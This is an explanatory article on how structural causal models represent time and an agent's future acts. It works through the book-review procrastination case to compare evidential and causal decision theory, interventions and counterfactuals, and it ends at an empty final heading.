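# How causal models represent an agent's own future actions without a privileged present

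## Causal models and the two meanings of "the present"

A causal model is a mathematical description of what depends on what, such as how a patient's recovery depends on whether she took a drug, or how the height of a flame depends on how far someone has turned the knob. The approach goes back to statistical work in the 1920s, particularly by the American biologist Sewall Wright, and economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have all worked on it since. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, can use a causal model to work out what would follow from each action the agent might take.

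Such a model is awkward, though, for an agent who is about to act. A model of her week contains Monday's events, Friday's events and the dependencies among them. She is somewhere in that week, with some of her acts behind her and others still to come, but the model doesn't represent where. Does she need it to, and if it doesn't, how far can she get in reasoning about her future choices?

### What a causal model contains

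The usual definition comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) gives it as a list of four items, ⟨U, V, F, P(u)⟩, which together make up a structural causal model:

- U, the outside factors (the literature also calls them exogenous or background variables), whose values come from beyond the model;
- V, the inside or endogenous variables, whose values the model accounts for;
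- F, a set of equations, one for each inside variable, which fix its value from its direct causes;
- P(u), a probability distribution over the values of the outside factors.

The equations give the model its causal content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces them with a gas grill. The gas level is the gas supply (1 if there is one, 0 if not) times the knob setting (0 to 3). The flame is the gas level times the igniter (1 if somebody presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks is the flame times the meat's position (1 if it is on the grill, 0 if not). If somebody connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter, and puts the meat on, the equations give a flame of 3 and meat well done. The grill also needs oxygen, but the model has no variable for it and is built on the assumption that there is enough.

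Each equation has an effect on the left and its causes on the right. One could rearrange the flame equation to calculate the gas level from the flame, but the result would be wrong as a causal claim about the grill, because someone who forces the flame down to 1 by other means leaves the gas level at 3. Pearl's do-operator makes this asymmetry between cause and effect precise by replacing one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations alone.

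The equations give a graph with an arrow to each variable from every other variable that appears in its equation. These other variables are its parents, or direct causes. Whether a cause is direct depends on the choice of variables. If the model adds a variable for whether gas reaches the burner, the gas level is no longer a direct cause of the flame. The graph contains less information than the equations, since an arrow shows that one variable depends on another but not how. The standard assumption is that the graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A full set of values for the outside factors, called a context, then determines the value of every other variable.

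An agent seldom knows the context, and this is where the probabilities come in. Every context yields exactly one outcome for the inside variables, so a distribution over contexts yields a distribution over outcomes. If the outside factors are independent of one another, that distribution has a convenient form, as Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991. Writing PA(Xᵢ) for the parents of Xᵢ, the joint probability of all the inside variables is

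P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | PA(Xₙ)).

The derivation starts by listing the variables so that causes come before effects. Probability theory alone gives their joint probability as the probability of the first variable, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Once the values of a variable's parents are known, the other earlier variables give no further information about it, so they can be dropped, which leaves the formula above. Dropping them can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. Ten yes-or-no variables require 1,023 in general, but only 19 if they form a single chain. The formula depends on the outside factors being independent, and may fail if two variables share a cause that the modeller has left out.

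### Dates without a "now"

None of the four items mentions time. The grill model has no dates, only an order of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models treats temporal order as an extra assumption, which one theorem needs to recover the graph from the probabilities. Where timing matters, modellers build it into the variables. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) describes the most direct way, the "full time graph", which has a separate copy of every variable for every time step. A car's speed at step 4 and its speed at step 5 are then two variables, and an arrow can run from the earlier to the later. Likewise, "he accepts on Monday" is one variable and "he accepts on Tuesday" is another. A variable tied to a date or an event, and never to "now" or "tomorrow", is a tenseless variable.

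Dates also remove many loops. Suppose a person's mood affects her work and her work affects her mood, so that a graph without dates has a cycle. Once the variables are dated, Monday's mood affects Tuesday's work, which affects Wednesday's mood, and no variable is among its own causes.

Some graphs do use relative times, but this does not give the model a present. The paper on autonomous vehicles also describes a "window graph", which has one copy of each variable for the current step and one for each earlier step, up to the longest delay that matters. "The current step" stands for each step in turn. A window graph is adequate only if the same dependencies hold throughout the period, so it cannot single out one step as the one the agent has reached.

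The clearest evidence that causal models lack a "now" is that adding tense to them requires specifying a moment of evaluation. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) starts with the ordinary language of causal models, in which a model and a context are enough to settle whether a sentence is true, whether it is "the bottle shatters" or "if Suzy had not thrown her rock, the bottle would still have shattered". The paper then adds operators for "next", "previously", "until" and "since". To evaluate a sentence in this extended language, one also needs starting values for the variables and a moment t.

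Their example of a medicine that works only when taken on two consecutive days shows what t contributes. Suppose the patient has the treatment at steps 1 and 2 and recovers at step 3. The sentence "she had the treatment at the previous step" is true at steps 2 and 3 and false at steps 1 and 4, even though the course of events is the same and only t differs. Since t is not a variable of the model and no equation produces it, whoever evaluates the sentence has to supply it. Interventions in this framework are also dated, in that they set a variable to a value at step n, never "now".

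Adding a clock to the model does not tell the agent which step is the present. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a model with a clock, in which an agent has an eight-hour task to finish by the end of Friday and three variables track the day, hour and minute. The day variable is Monday at some steps and Friday at others, and the model does not mark any of these values as the current one. An agent who knows that the clock shows Monday at step 1 still cannot tell from this whether it is at step 1.

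### Two questions about the present

Philosophers of time distinguish tensed from tenseless descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time* contrasts the tensed "Sullivan is eating a burrito", which stops being true when she finishes her lunch, with a tenseless sentence that gives the hour and date at which she eats it and that, if true, is always true. J.M.E. McTaggart drew a related distinction in 1908 between ordering events as past, present and future, where their positions keep changing, and ordering them as earlier and later than one another, where their positions never change. A causal model with dated variables is a tenseless description, and its only temporal order is earlier and later. Some philosophers think such a description can capture every fact about time. They often also accept the block universe view, on which reality is a four-dimensional whole where past,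 present and future events all exist, and "now", much like "here", picks out the speaker's own position. Their opponents hold that one moment really is present, that which moment is present changes, and that any accurate account of the world must therefore use tense.

A causal model can include a variable for Friday's act, and even give it a value, without implying that the act has already happened by Monday. The philosopher Jenann Ismael makes an argument about the block universe in *Rethinking Time and Determinism* that also applies here. The block universe can make deliberation look futile, because Friday's events seem to be there already when someone deliberates on Monday. Ismael thinks this impression is confused. In her view, a four-dimensional representation is what history looks like when time is among the things represented, and each event in it happens only at its own time. To think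 of the future as "already there" is to picture the whole block from outside, existing in a second time, and there is no second time. She adds that relativity has no universe-wide "now" either, only a past and a future relative to each point.

The phrase "privileged present" can mean either an objective present (a moment that is now regardless of anyone's point of view) or a marker in an agent's representation that the agent uses to keep track of which decision it is making. Whether there is an objective present is a question in metaphysics, while the need for a marker depends on what an agent's picture of the world must include for the agent to act on it.

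Whether there is an objective present and how an agent represents the present are independent questions. If the block universe view is correct, an academic with a true and complete calendar of her week may still have to recognise that the moment for answering a letter has come, and many philosophers think she needs a thought with "now" in it to do so. If there is an objective present, it will not help her unless she keeps track of it in her own thinking. She can use the same causal model in either case, because events are still earlier and later than one another even if one of them is also present. Some who believe in an objective present also hold that statements about undecided future events are not yet true or false. They can still accept the model's probabilities for Friday while denying that the outside factors that bear on Friday have values yet. The theory of choice depends on the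 agent's representation, so it can leave the metaphysics unsettled.

### The book-review case

An academic receives an invitation to review a book. He must answer on Monday, and if he accepts he must write the review on Friday. The case derives from one that Holly Smith published in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Professor Procrastinate can agree or decline to comment on a graduate student's paper. If she agrees and comments, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student finds a weaker commentator and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then does nothing, which is what she would freely do if she agreed, the student gets no offer. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) made the case famous, using a book review instead of the student's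 paper. Philosophers still disagree about whether the professor ought to accept.

The published versions stipulate what the professor would do. The story is easier to turn into a causal model if he is unsure what he would do and we add some numbers, which are purely illustrative. The model has four inside variables.

- S is his character, which is in place before Monday: 1 if he is diligent, with probability 0.4, and 0 if he is dilatory, with probability 0.6. He does not know which he is.
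- A is whether he accepts on Monday. The probability that he does is 0.9 if he is diligent and 0.3 if he is dilatory.
- W is whether he writes the review on Friday. He does so only if he has accepted and is diligent, so W = A × S.
- V is the value of the result: 10 if he accepts and writes, 5 if he declines, 0 if he accepts and does not write.

The model also has two independent outside factors. One determines his character. The other covers everything else that influences his decision on Monday, such as his mood or how flattering the invitation is. We can treat this second factor as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. A diligent man accepts if the number is below 0.9, and a dilatory man accepts if it is below 0.3. No outside factor directly affects W. This is a simplification, since it means that a diligent man writes his review even if he has influenza.

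The graph has five arrows. Arrows run from his character to accepting and to writing, from accepting to writing, and from both accepting and writing to the value of the result. His character affects the result only through what he does, but the model must include it because it is a common cause of accepting and writing. A modeller who left it out would wrongly attribute some of its influence on what he does on Friday to Monday's acceptance.

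V is determined by the other variables, so the factorisation is P(S, A, W) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(W | A, S). Only four combinations of S, A and W have nonzero probability.

| Character | Monday | Friday | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | Accepts | Writes | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 10 |
| Diligent | Declines | Does not write | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 5 |
| Dilatory | Accepts | Does not write | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0 |
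| Dilatory | Declines | Does not write | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 5 |

A colleague who only wanted to forecast the week could stop here, with a 0.54 probability that the academic accepts, a 0.36 probability of a finished review, and an expected value of 5.9. The academic has to choose, so he needs to know which parts of the model to treat as options.

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) show that if someone's preferences among interventions obey certain axioms, she can be described as maximising expected utility relative to some causal model, with a probability attached to each context and a utility to each complete outcome. In their framework, a decision maker can intervene only on inside variables, and which variables count as inside depends on who is deciding. The interest rate is an inside variable for the Federal Reserve when it sets rates, but is better treated as an outside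 variable for a firm deciding whether to borrow at the going rate.

Being inside the model is not enough to make a variable the academic's to set. His character is inside the model, and he cannot make himself diligent by Monday morning. It is also not enough that the choice is his rather than the editor's, because Monday's answer (A) and Friday's writing (W) are both his acts, and the model represents them in much the same way, each with a date and an equation. If he treats only A as his to set, W still follows its equation, and accepting leads to a review only if he turns out to be diligent. If he treats both as his to set, he has the option of accepting and writing, which is worth 10, far more than any other option. By Friday he will have answered the invitation and only the writing will remain, but the variables, arrows and numbers will be the same as on Monday. Which of those variables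 should he treat as his to set?

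## Acts as interventions

Suppose that on Monday the academic treats only his answer to the invitation (A) as his to set, and lets Friday's writing (W) follow its equation. A is then an intervention target, meaning a variable that an agent treats as set by his choice when he evaluates his options. To evaluate accepting, he needs to know what the model implies if he sets A to 1. Pearl's do-operator provides a method for working this out.

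### Replacing an equation

The intervention do(A=1) takes three steps.

1. Delete the equation for A, which made his answer depend on his character and mood.
2. Put A = 1 in its place.
3. Recompute the other variables in causal order, leaving their equations and the probabilities of the outside factors alone.

His character comes before his answer, so the new equation doesn't affect it, and he is still diligent with probability 0.4. Friday's equation, W = A × S, reduces to W = S, so he writes the review if and only if he is diligent. The result is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so the expected value is 4. The same steps for do(A=0) give an expected value of 5, because if he declines, he has no review to write and his character no longer matters. On the graph, either intervention removes the arrow from character to acceptance and leaves the other four.

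One can also work directly with the probabilities. An intervention on Xⱼ removes the factor for Xⱼ from the factorised joint probability and keeps the rest, with paᵢ standing for the values of Xᵢ's parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every i except j,

for combinations of values in which Xⱼ = x. All other combinations get probability 0. This is the truncated factorisation. In the review case the factor P(A | S) drops out, which leaves P(S, W | do(A=1)) = P(S) × P(W | A=1, S).

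Conditioning on the news that he accepts also discards the cases in which he declines, but it divides each remaining probability by the overall probability that he accepts (0.54). Intervening divides each one by the probability that a man of that character would accept, which is 0.9 for a diligent man and 0.3 for a dilatory one.

| Case | Original probability | After learning that A = 1 | After do(A=1) |
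|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent, accepts, writes | 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.54 = 2/3 | 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4 |
| Dilatory, accepts, does not write | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.54 = 1/3 | 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Expected value | | 6.67 | 4 |

A colleague who hears that he has accepted should raise her probability that he is diligent from 0.4 to 2/3, because diligent people accept three times as often as dilatory ones. She should then expect a result worth 6.67. If she had made him accept by answering the editor in his name, she would have learned nothing about his character and should expect a result worth 4.

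### Evidential and causal decision theory

Declining is worth 5 on either calculation. The academic should therefore accept if he calculates by conditioning and decline if he calculates by intervening. The two main theories of rational choice, evidential and causal decision theory, disagree in the same way.

According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the option that would be the best news. The usual formula, which Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, gives the value of an option x as

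Σ P(y | x) × V(x, y),

where the sum runs over the possible states y, and V(x, y) is the value of doing x in state y. For accepting, this is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 6.67.

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the option that she expects to bring about the best results. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, set out the version due to the philosopher David Lewis. It relies on dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how outcomes depend on what the agent does. If C(K) is her degree of belief in hypothesis K, an option's value is

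Σ C(K) × (the value of what the option would bring about if K is true).

The academic has two dependency hypotheses: that he is diligent, with probability 0.4, and that he is dilatory, with probability 0.6. Accepting would bring 10 if he is diligent and 0 if he is dilatory, while declining would bring 5 either way. Since his answer has no effect on which hypothesis is true, he uses the same probabilities for both options. The expected value is then 4 for accepting and 5 for declining, the same as with the do-operator.

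A causal theorist will say that accepting in order to become probably diligent only gives him good news about his character, because Monday's answer cannot change the character he already has. An evidential theorist will reply that academics like him who accept get 6.67 on average, while those who decline get 5. The same disagreement is central to Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice and paid out accordingly.

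Some evidential theorists, including Ellery Eells and Huw Price, have argued that the two theories seldom conflict in practice, because an agent usually knows something about his own inclinations. If the academic already feels drawn to accept, and his character affects his answer only through that feeling, then accepting gives him no further evidence about his character. Stern notes that this reply is now widely thought to fail in some cases. For instance, it fails if diligent men are more likely to follow through on their inclinations, since the act is then further evidence of diligence even for someone who knows how he feels.

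### Putting the intervention into the model

The do-operator turns one model into another. The statistician Philip Dawid has developed an alternative notation that keeps a single model and adds a switch called a regime variable. In the review case, the switch R has three settings: idle, accept and decline. When R is idle, A follows its usual equation. When R is set to accept or decline, A takes that value whatever the academic's character. The probability of diligence given do(A=1) is then the probability given R = accept, which is 0.4, whereas the probability given A = 1 with R idle is 2/3. Dawid uses the switch to indicate which circumstances the other probabilities describe, and does not treat it as a random event with its own probability. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber also argues that the probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain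 kind.

The switch helps explain Pearl's distinction between acts and actions, though most decision theorists use the words interchangeably. To an observer, what the academic does on Monday is an act, an event with causes, which she can predict and use as evidence. To the academic, while he deliberates, accepting is an action, one of the options whose consequences he wants to compare. The observer's probabilities apply to the idle setting and the academic's to the other two, so her 2/3 and his 0.4 do not conflict. An evidential theorist can accept this and still ask why the academic should ignore what an observer would infer, given that he knows everything she knows.

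### Is choosing a kind of intervening?

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), proposed that causal and evidential decision theorists do not disagree about rational choice. Both can use Jeffrey's formula, provided that they condition on the right event, which is either the act itself or an intervention that produces it. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes them as saying that the causal theorist thinks an intervention occurs when someone decides and that the evidential theorist "thinks otherwise". The dispute would then be about the causes of decisions. Pearl and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock have endorsed the suggestion that causal models can provide a causal decision theory in this way.

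The argument depends on the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything except its effects. An intervention has no causes in the model, so it should be independent of everything it does not affect. Conditioning on an intervention to accept would therefore leave the probability of diligence at 0.4.

Stern finds two gaps in this argument. The first concerns agents who already know something about the effects of their choice. He imagines a pregnant woman who has learned from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so does a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. Taking up smoking would explain the low weight and so make the genetic condition less likely. Jeffrey's formula therefore gives her a reason to smoke, even though smoking cannot change the baby's genes.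 Treating her choice as an intervention does not help, because the choice and the condition have a common effect whose value she already knows. Such evidence is rare, but Stern lists Hitchcock among several philosophers who think a decision theory should cover it.

The second gap can arise in ordinary decisions, because agents are often unsure which probabilities are correct. Suppose, in a variant of the review case, that the academic divides his belief equally between two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that he is diligent is 0.7 and the chance that he intervenes to accept is 0.8. On the second, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. His choice is independent of his character on each hypothesis, and his overall probability of being diligent is still 0.4. But intervening to accept is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. His probability of being diligent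 therefore rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Accepting now looks better than declining, by 5.8 to 5, because of a correlation that his choice does not cause.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids this result with a variant of Lewis's theory. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, writes the formula as

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(O | do(A), K) × V(O),

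where Cr stands for the agent's degrees of belief, the first sum runs over causal models K and the second over outcomes O. The agent evaluates the intervention separately within each model and then averages the results, using his present confidence in each. The academic gets 7 from accepting on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second, which average to 4, so he declines.

Schwarz then argued that this theory does not need interventions. The academic could use one model in which he is certainly diligent and another in which he is certainly dilatory. Within each model, his answer is no evidence about his character, so ordinary conditioning gives accepting a value of 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and the weighted average is again 4. Schwarz partly retracted this in a later post, *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. If the academic is certain to be diligent, the arrow from character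 to answer makes no difference to the probabilities, and a standard axiom forbids such arrows. Someone who keeps to orthodox models must therefore put both possible characters in a single model, and then needs interventions to stop the academic's acceptance from counting as evidence of diligence.

Stern has since suggested saving the original proposal by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. In the stronger version, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance. The weaker version requires only that the agent be certain of the chances. Either would close the second gap, since two hypotheses that agree on the chance of accepting cannot gain or lose support when the agent accepts. The stronger version also deals with the oracle, whose news would make the chances unequal. However, people often come to a decision strongly disposed toward one option. Stern admits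 that the equal-chances view may be naive, and says that its failure would count against causal verdicts within the interventionist approach.

### Real choices have causes

All these proposals treat the academic's answer as if nothing in the model had caused it, although the model includes an arrow from his character to his answer. In the technical sense, an intervention on A is a cause of A that is independent of A's other causes. The review case has something close to this in the random number that stands for his mood. If the number is below 0.3, he accepts whatever his character, and his probability of being diligent stays at 0.4. But he does not choose his mood. Schwarz gives the example of random electromagnetic fluctuations in an agent's muscles, which would qualify as interventions although she does not control them. If the academic's character fully determined his answer, there would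 be no independent cause to serve as an intervention, yet he would still have a decision to make.

A defender can concede much of this. Stern describes an agent who is confident that she is not intervening, but thinks that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices and that genuine choices are interventions. The agent sets aside the possibility that she is not intervening and decides as if she were. She can calculate with the do-operator even if no uncaused event occurs, but she needs some reason to evaluate her options this way when she knows that her choice will have causes.

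In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz thinks that our ordinary judgements about choice contain the same puzzle. Jack has to go to town and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. It would be absurd to tell him to hire it because he would then be rich, or to avoid it because only a brain tumour could make him so reckless. We judge hiring the limousine by its consequences and ignore what would have led him to do it.

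Schwarz's other example makes it harder to say what we are supposing when we do this. Jocasta believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws, L. Someone asks her whether it does, and she wants only to tell the truth, so she should say yes. To work out what would have happened if she had said no, Lewis's account of counterfactuals keeps the past as it was and allows a small violation of the laws just before her answer. L would then have been false, and "no" would have been true. If she is slightly unsure of L, "no" even comes out as the better answer, because it would be true whether or not L holds, while "yes" is true only if L holds. Other philosophers, such as Cian Dorr, keep the laws and let the past vary instead, but they have the same problem if the question is about a past event that would have been different had she answered no.

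To get the right verdict, we want to keep both the laws and the past fixed while changing her answer, but this is impossible in any world that obeys L. A causal model can easily represent this change. If it has one variable for whether L holds and another for her answer, with no arrow from the answer to L, then setting her answer to "no" leaves L true and makes her answer false. But she is then considering something that could not happen if her beliefs are correct.

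Schwarz explains how this way of thinking could be useful by imagining the design of a robot. Its processor chooses among basic motor commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, and each command normally sends a signal down one wire. Its database records what each command tends to bring about. For instance, X₂ usually raises the left arm, but presses it against the wall if a wall is in the way. The commands don't describe physical events, not even the signals in the wires. The designer deliberately leaves out of the database any information about what causes the robot to choose one command over another, because a robot with beliefs about those causes might pick a command merely because it goes with a more attractive past, which the robot cannot affect.

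From the robot's own point of view, its options have effects but no causes. Schwarz suspects evolution designed us in roughly this way. He does not think the resulting picture is true, since the command is a fiction and the signal in the wire has ordinary physical causes. But he knows of no alternative that is both accurate and workable, and thinks the best we can do may be to play along with the fiction.

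This explains why an agent might evaluate options as interventions without believing that she stands outside the causal order. It is weaker as an argument for causal decision theory. The designer's reason for leaving out the causes is that the robot should not reason backwards from its choices to the past, but evidential theorists deny that such reasoning is always a mistake. The account is also limited to the present, because Schwarz claims only that an agent can be sure which commands are available now, and she may not know what she will be able to do later. On Monday the academic can be certain that he is able to try to accept, but he cannot be as certain that he will be able to try to write on Friday.

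### When the past settles the choice

The difficulty is greater for an agent who believes in determinism. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, concludes that an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate causally. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which such an agent must choose between two bets. In the version from Solomon's (2018) talk, *Decision*, both bets are on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world determined that she will now take bet 2.

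| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Take bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She cannot affect yesterday's state, so a causal theorist gives P the same probability, p, under either option. Bet 1 is then worth 11p − 1 dollars and bet 2 is worth 11p − 10, so bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. But if she is certain of determinism, she knows that she will take bet 2 if P is true and bet 1 if it is false. She is therefore sure to lose a dollar if she takes bet 1 and to win a dollar if she takes bet 2. Ahmed regards such cases as counterexamples to causal decision theory.

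Solomon thinks the theory gives no answer here, rather than a wrong one. If P is true, she cannot take bet 1, so the $10 in that cell is assigned to an impossible outcome, which he argues has no value to put into the sum. One could ask what would happen if yesterday's state had determined her to take bet 2 and she took bet 1 anyway. That would require a miracle, a different past or different laws, and she is certain that the actual world is not like that. The causal theorist also cannot give the impossible cells zero probability, because the theory relies on the rule that she cannot influence the probability of past states in Newcomb's problem.

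Solomon favours having her represent her present choice as an intervention and leave out the possibility that anything has determined it. P is then false, so she takes bet 1 to lose $1 instead of $10. He argues that if nothing has determined the choice, leaving out determinism makes her beliefs more accurate, and if the choice is fixed however she deliberates, what she leaves out makes no difference. The remaining possibility is that the past determines her choice by determining her deliberation. In that case it also determines how she decides to represent the choice, and the same question arises about that decision, and so on without end. Solomon says the only way to stop this regress is to assume that none of these decisions is determined through deliberation. A determinist has little reason to grant that assumption, since she thinks all her decisions are determined in that way.

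In Sandgren and Williamson's selective causal decision theory, the agent can still believe in determinism. She ignores any combination of an option and a dependency hypothesis that she knows would break the laws of nature. She then rescales her remaining probabilities, separately for each option, and applies Lewis's formula. Only the loss of $1 remains for bet 1 and only the gain of $1 for bet 2, so she takes bet 2. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* similarly proposes that an agent should evaluate an option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that her decision does not affect. By contrast, Fusco defends causal decision theory against Ahmed's cases and related ones from Adam Elga. Her defence treats laws as a kind of predictor and also draws on how an option's value can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose it.

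A version of the review case raises the same problem. Suppose that diligent men always accept and dilatory men never do. If the academic learned that he had accepted, he would be certain that he was diligent, so accepting is worth 10 as news. The intervention do(A=1) still gives 4, because deleting the equation for A leaves a probability of 0.6 that he is dilatory and accepts anyway, which the original equations rule out. If the link between character and answer is a law of nature and he knows it, selective causal decision theory excludes that combination and gives 10, the same as evidential decision theory. This result is awkward for a causal theory because accepting still does not make him diligent. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts whether the selective theory can keep the causal verdict in every version of Newcomb's problem.

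With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, his character and the random number together still determine his answer, but he does not know what it will be. A procrastinator may well accept. Sandgren and Williamson allow agents in this position to weigh every outcome in the ordinary causal way. Accepting is then worth 4 to him and declining 5, even if he is sure that something has already determined which he will do.

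## Counterfactuals about past and future acts

By Saturday the academic knows that he accepted the invitation and wrote nothing, a result worth 0. He wonders whether he would have done better to decline. On Monday he could use do(A=0) to work out what to expect from declining, given how little he knew about himself. He now knows more, and his question is about this particular week, with the character and mood he actually had.

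Pearl's method for such questions has three steps, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, list as abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the outside factors on the evidence.
2. Action: intervene to make the supposition true.
3. Prediction: recompute the other variables from the altered equations and the updated probabilities.

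### Looking back and looking ahead

The academic's evidence is that A = 1 and W = 0. Since W = A × S, he must be dilatory (S = 0). He accepted anyway, so the random number for his mood must have been below 0.3. He sets A to 0 and recomputes. He is still dilatory, there is still no review, and the result is worth 5, so declining would have been better.

He can also ask what would have happened if he had written the review. This time he sets W to 1 and leaves the equation for A unchanged. His mood and character stay the same, so he still accepts, and the result is worth 10. Because S is still 0, he is imagining a procrastinator who writes his review, which the original equation for W rules out.

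The first step matters more when the evidence does not settle whether he is diligent. Suppose he had declined on Monday and wondered on Tuesday what he had missed. Most people who decline are dilatory, so the probability that he is diligent falls from 0.4 to 0.04/0.46, or about 0.09. Setting A to 1 then gives an expected value of only 0.87, compared with 4 for the same intervention before he answered.

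| When he asks | Evidence | Probability that he is diligent | Intervention | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before answering | None | 0.4 | do(A=1) | 4 |
| Monday, before answering | None | 0.4 | do(A=0) | 5 |
| Tuesday, after declining | A = 0 | 0.09 | do(A=1) | 0.87 |
| Tuesday, after accepting | A = 1 | 0.67 | do(A=0) | 5 |
| Saturday | A = 1, W = 0 | 0 | do(A=0) | 5 |
| Saturday | A = 1, W = 0 | 0 | do(W=1) | 10 |

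The academic evaluates "if I were to accept" on Monday and "if I had accepted" on Tuesday by setting the same variable to the same value. The two evaluations differ only in the evidence he has. If he has no evidence yet, the first step changes nothing, and the procedure reduces to an ordinary intervention. An agent can therefore use counterfactuals to choose future acts as well as to regret past ones. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses this idea to build a theory of choice in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

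The table implies that the academic will think he chose correctly whichever answer he gives, because his answer is evidence about his character. If he declines, he will think on Tuesday that accepting would have been worth 0.87, less than the 5 from declining. If he accepts, he will expect 6.67 from having accepted, against 5 from declining. The two assessments don't contradict each other, since they rest on different evidence. On Monday he has neither piece of evidence unless he already knows what he will answer.

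### The order of interventions

Suppose the academic wants to evaluate the combination of accepting on Monday and writing on Friday. He doesn't have to set Monday's variable first. To see why, let X and Y be two different endogenous variables of a model M.

- Applying do(X=x) to M replaces the equation for X by X = x. Applying do(Y=y) to the result replaces the equation for Y by Y = y. Every other equation is as it was in M.
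- Applying do(Y=y) first and do(X=x) second also produces a model in which X = x, Y = y, and every other equation is as it was in M.
- The two models have the same equations and the same distribution over outside factors. They therefore give every variable the same value in every context, and the same probabilities overall.

The interventions commute, meaning that they give the same result in any order. The order in which a modeler edits the equations therefore need not follow the order of events, and he can start with Friday and work back to Monday.

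Halpern and Piermont conclude that the agent must be dynamically consistent, meaning that her preferences over whole sequences of acts agree with her preferences once she is partway through. Suppose she prefers setting Y to y and Z to z over setting Y to y and Z′ to z′. In the model that results from setting Y to y, she must prefer setting Z to z over setting Z′ to z′. For example, the academic prefers accepting and writing (10) to accepting and not writing (0), so once he has accepted (set A to 1), he must prefer writing to not writing.

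The conclusion is about what he prefers, but a procrastinator may well want to write his review on Friday and still not do it. The conclusion also covers only unconditional settings of variables. Halpern and Piermont present it in a closing discussion and leave the formal study of sequential decisions to later work.

### Moving between closest worlds

Causal models treat counterfactuals differently from the other main account, due to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On that account, "if he had declined, the result would have been worth 5" is true if the result is worth 5 in the closest possible world where he declines, or in all of them if several are equally close. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) treats an act that makes a sentence true as a move from the agent's world to the closest world where the sentence is true. A common requirement, called centering, is that the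 agent stays in the same world if the sentence is already true there.

*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends this to sequences of actions. An agent who does one thing and then another makes the first move, then makes the second from the world the first one led to. According to Halpern and Piermont, order can now matter because closeness is local, meaning that how close two worlds are depends on which world one is in. The closest world where two sentences are both true may differ greatly from the world one reaches by making them true in turn.

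We can illustrate this with the review case by treating its four possible combinations of character, answer and writing as the only possible worlds. We count worlds where the man has the same character as closer than worlds where he has the other. We start with the world where he is dilatory, accepts and doesn't write.

Suppose we first make it true that he writes. He writes in only one of the four worlds, where he is diligent and accepts, so we move there. We then make it true that he declines, and arrive at a diligent man who declines, with a result worth 5. If we reverse the order, the first move takes us to a dilatory man who declines. The second undoes the first by taking us to the only world with a review, where he accepts and the result is worth 10. In the causal model, the second move cannot undo the first, because the equation A = 0 stays in place when the equation for W changes.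 Both orders lead to a man who declines and writes a review anyway, which is worth 5.

The two accounts are closer than this example suggests, because a closest-world structure can also contain worlds that break the equations. Halpern's *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) identifies a class of closest-world structures that validates exactly the same formulas as acyclic causal models, in the language that Pearl and David Galles used for interventions. That language allows interventions on several variables at once but doesn't allow nested counterfactuals.

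Closest-world models handle vague suppositions more flexibly than interventions do. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit number. He runs away and the bomb explodes. In a closest-world model, whether it would have exploded if he hadn't run depends on what he would have entered, which depends on whether he knows the number. An intervention has to specify what he does instead of running.

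### Where order returns

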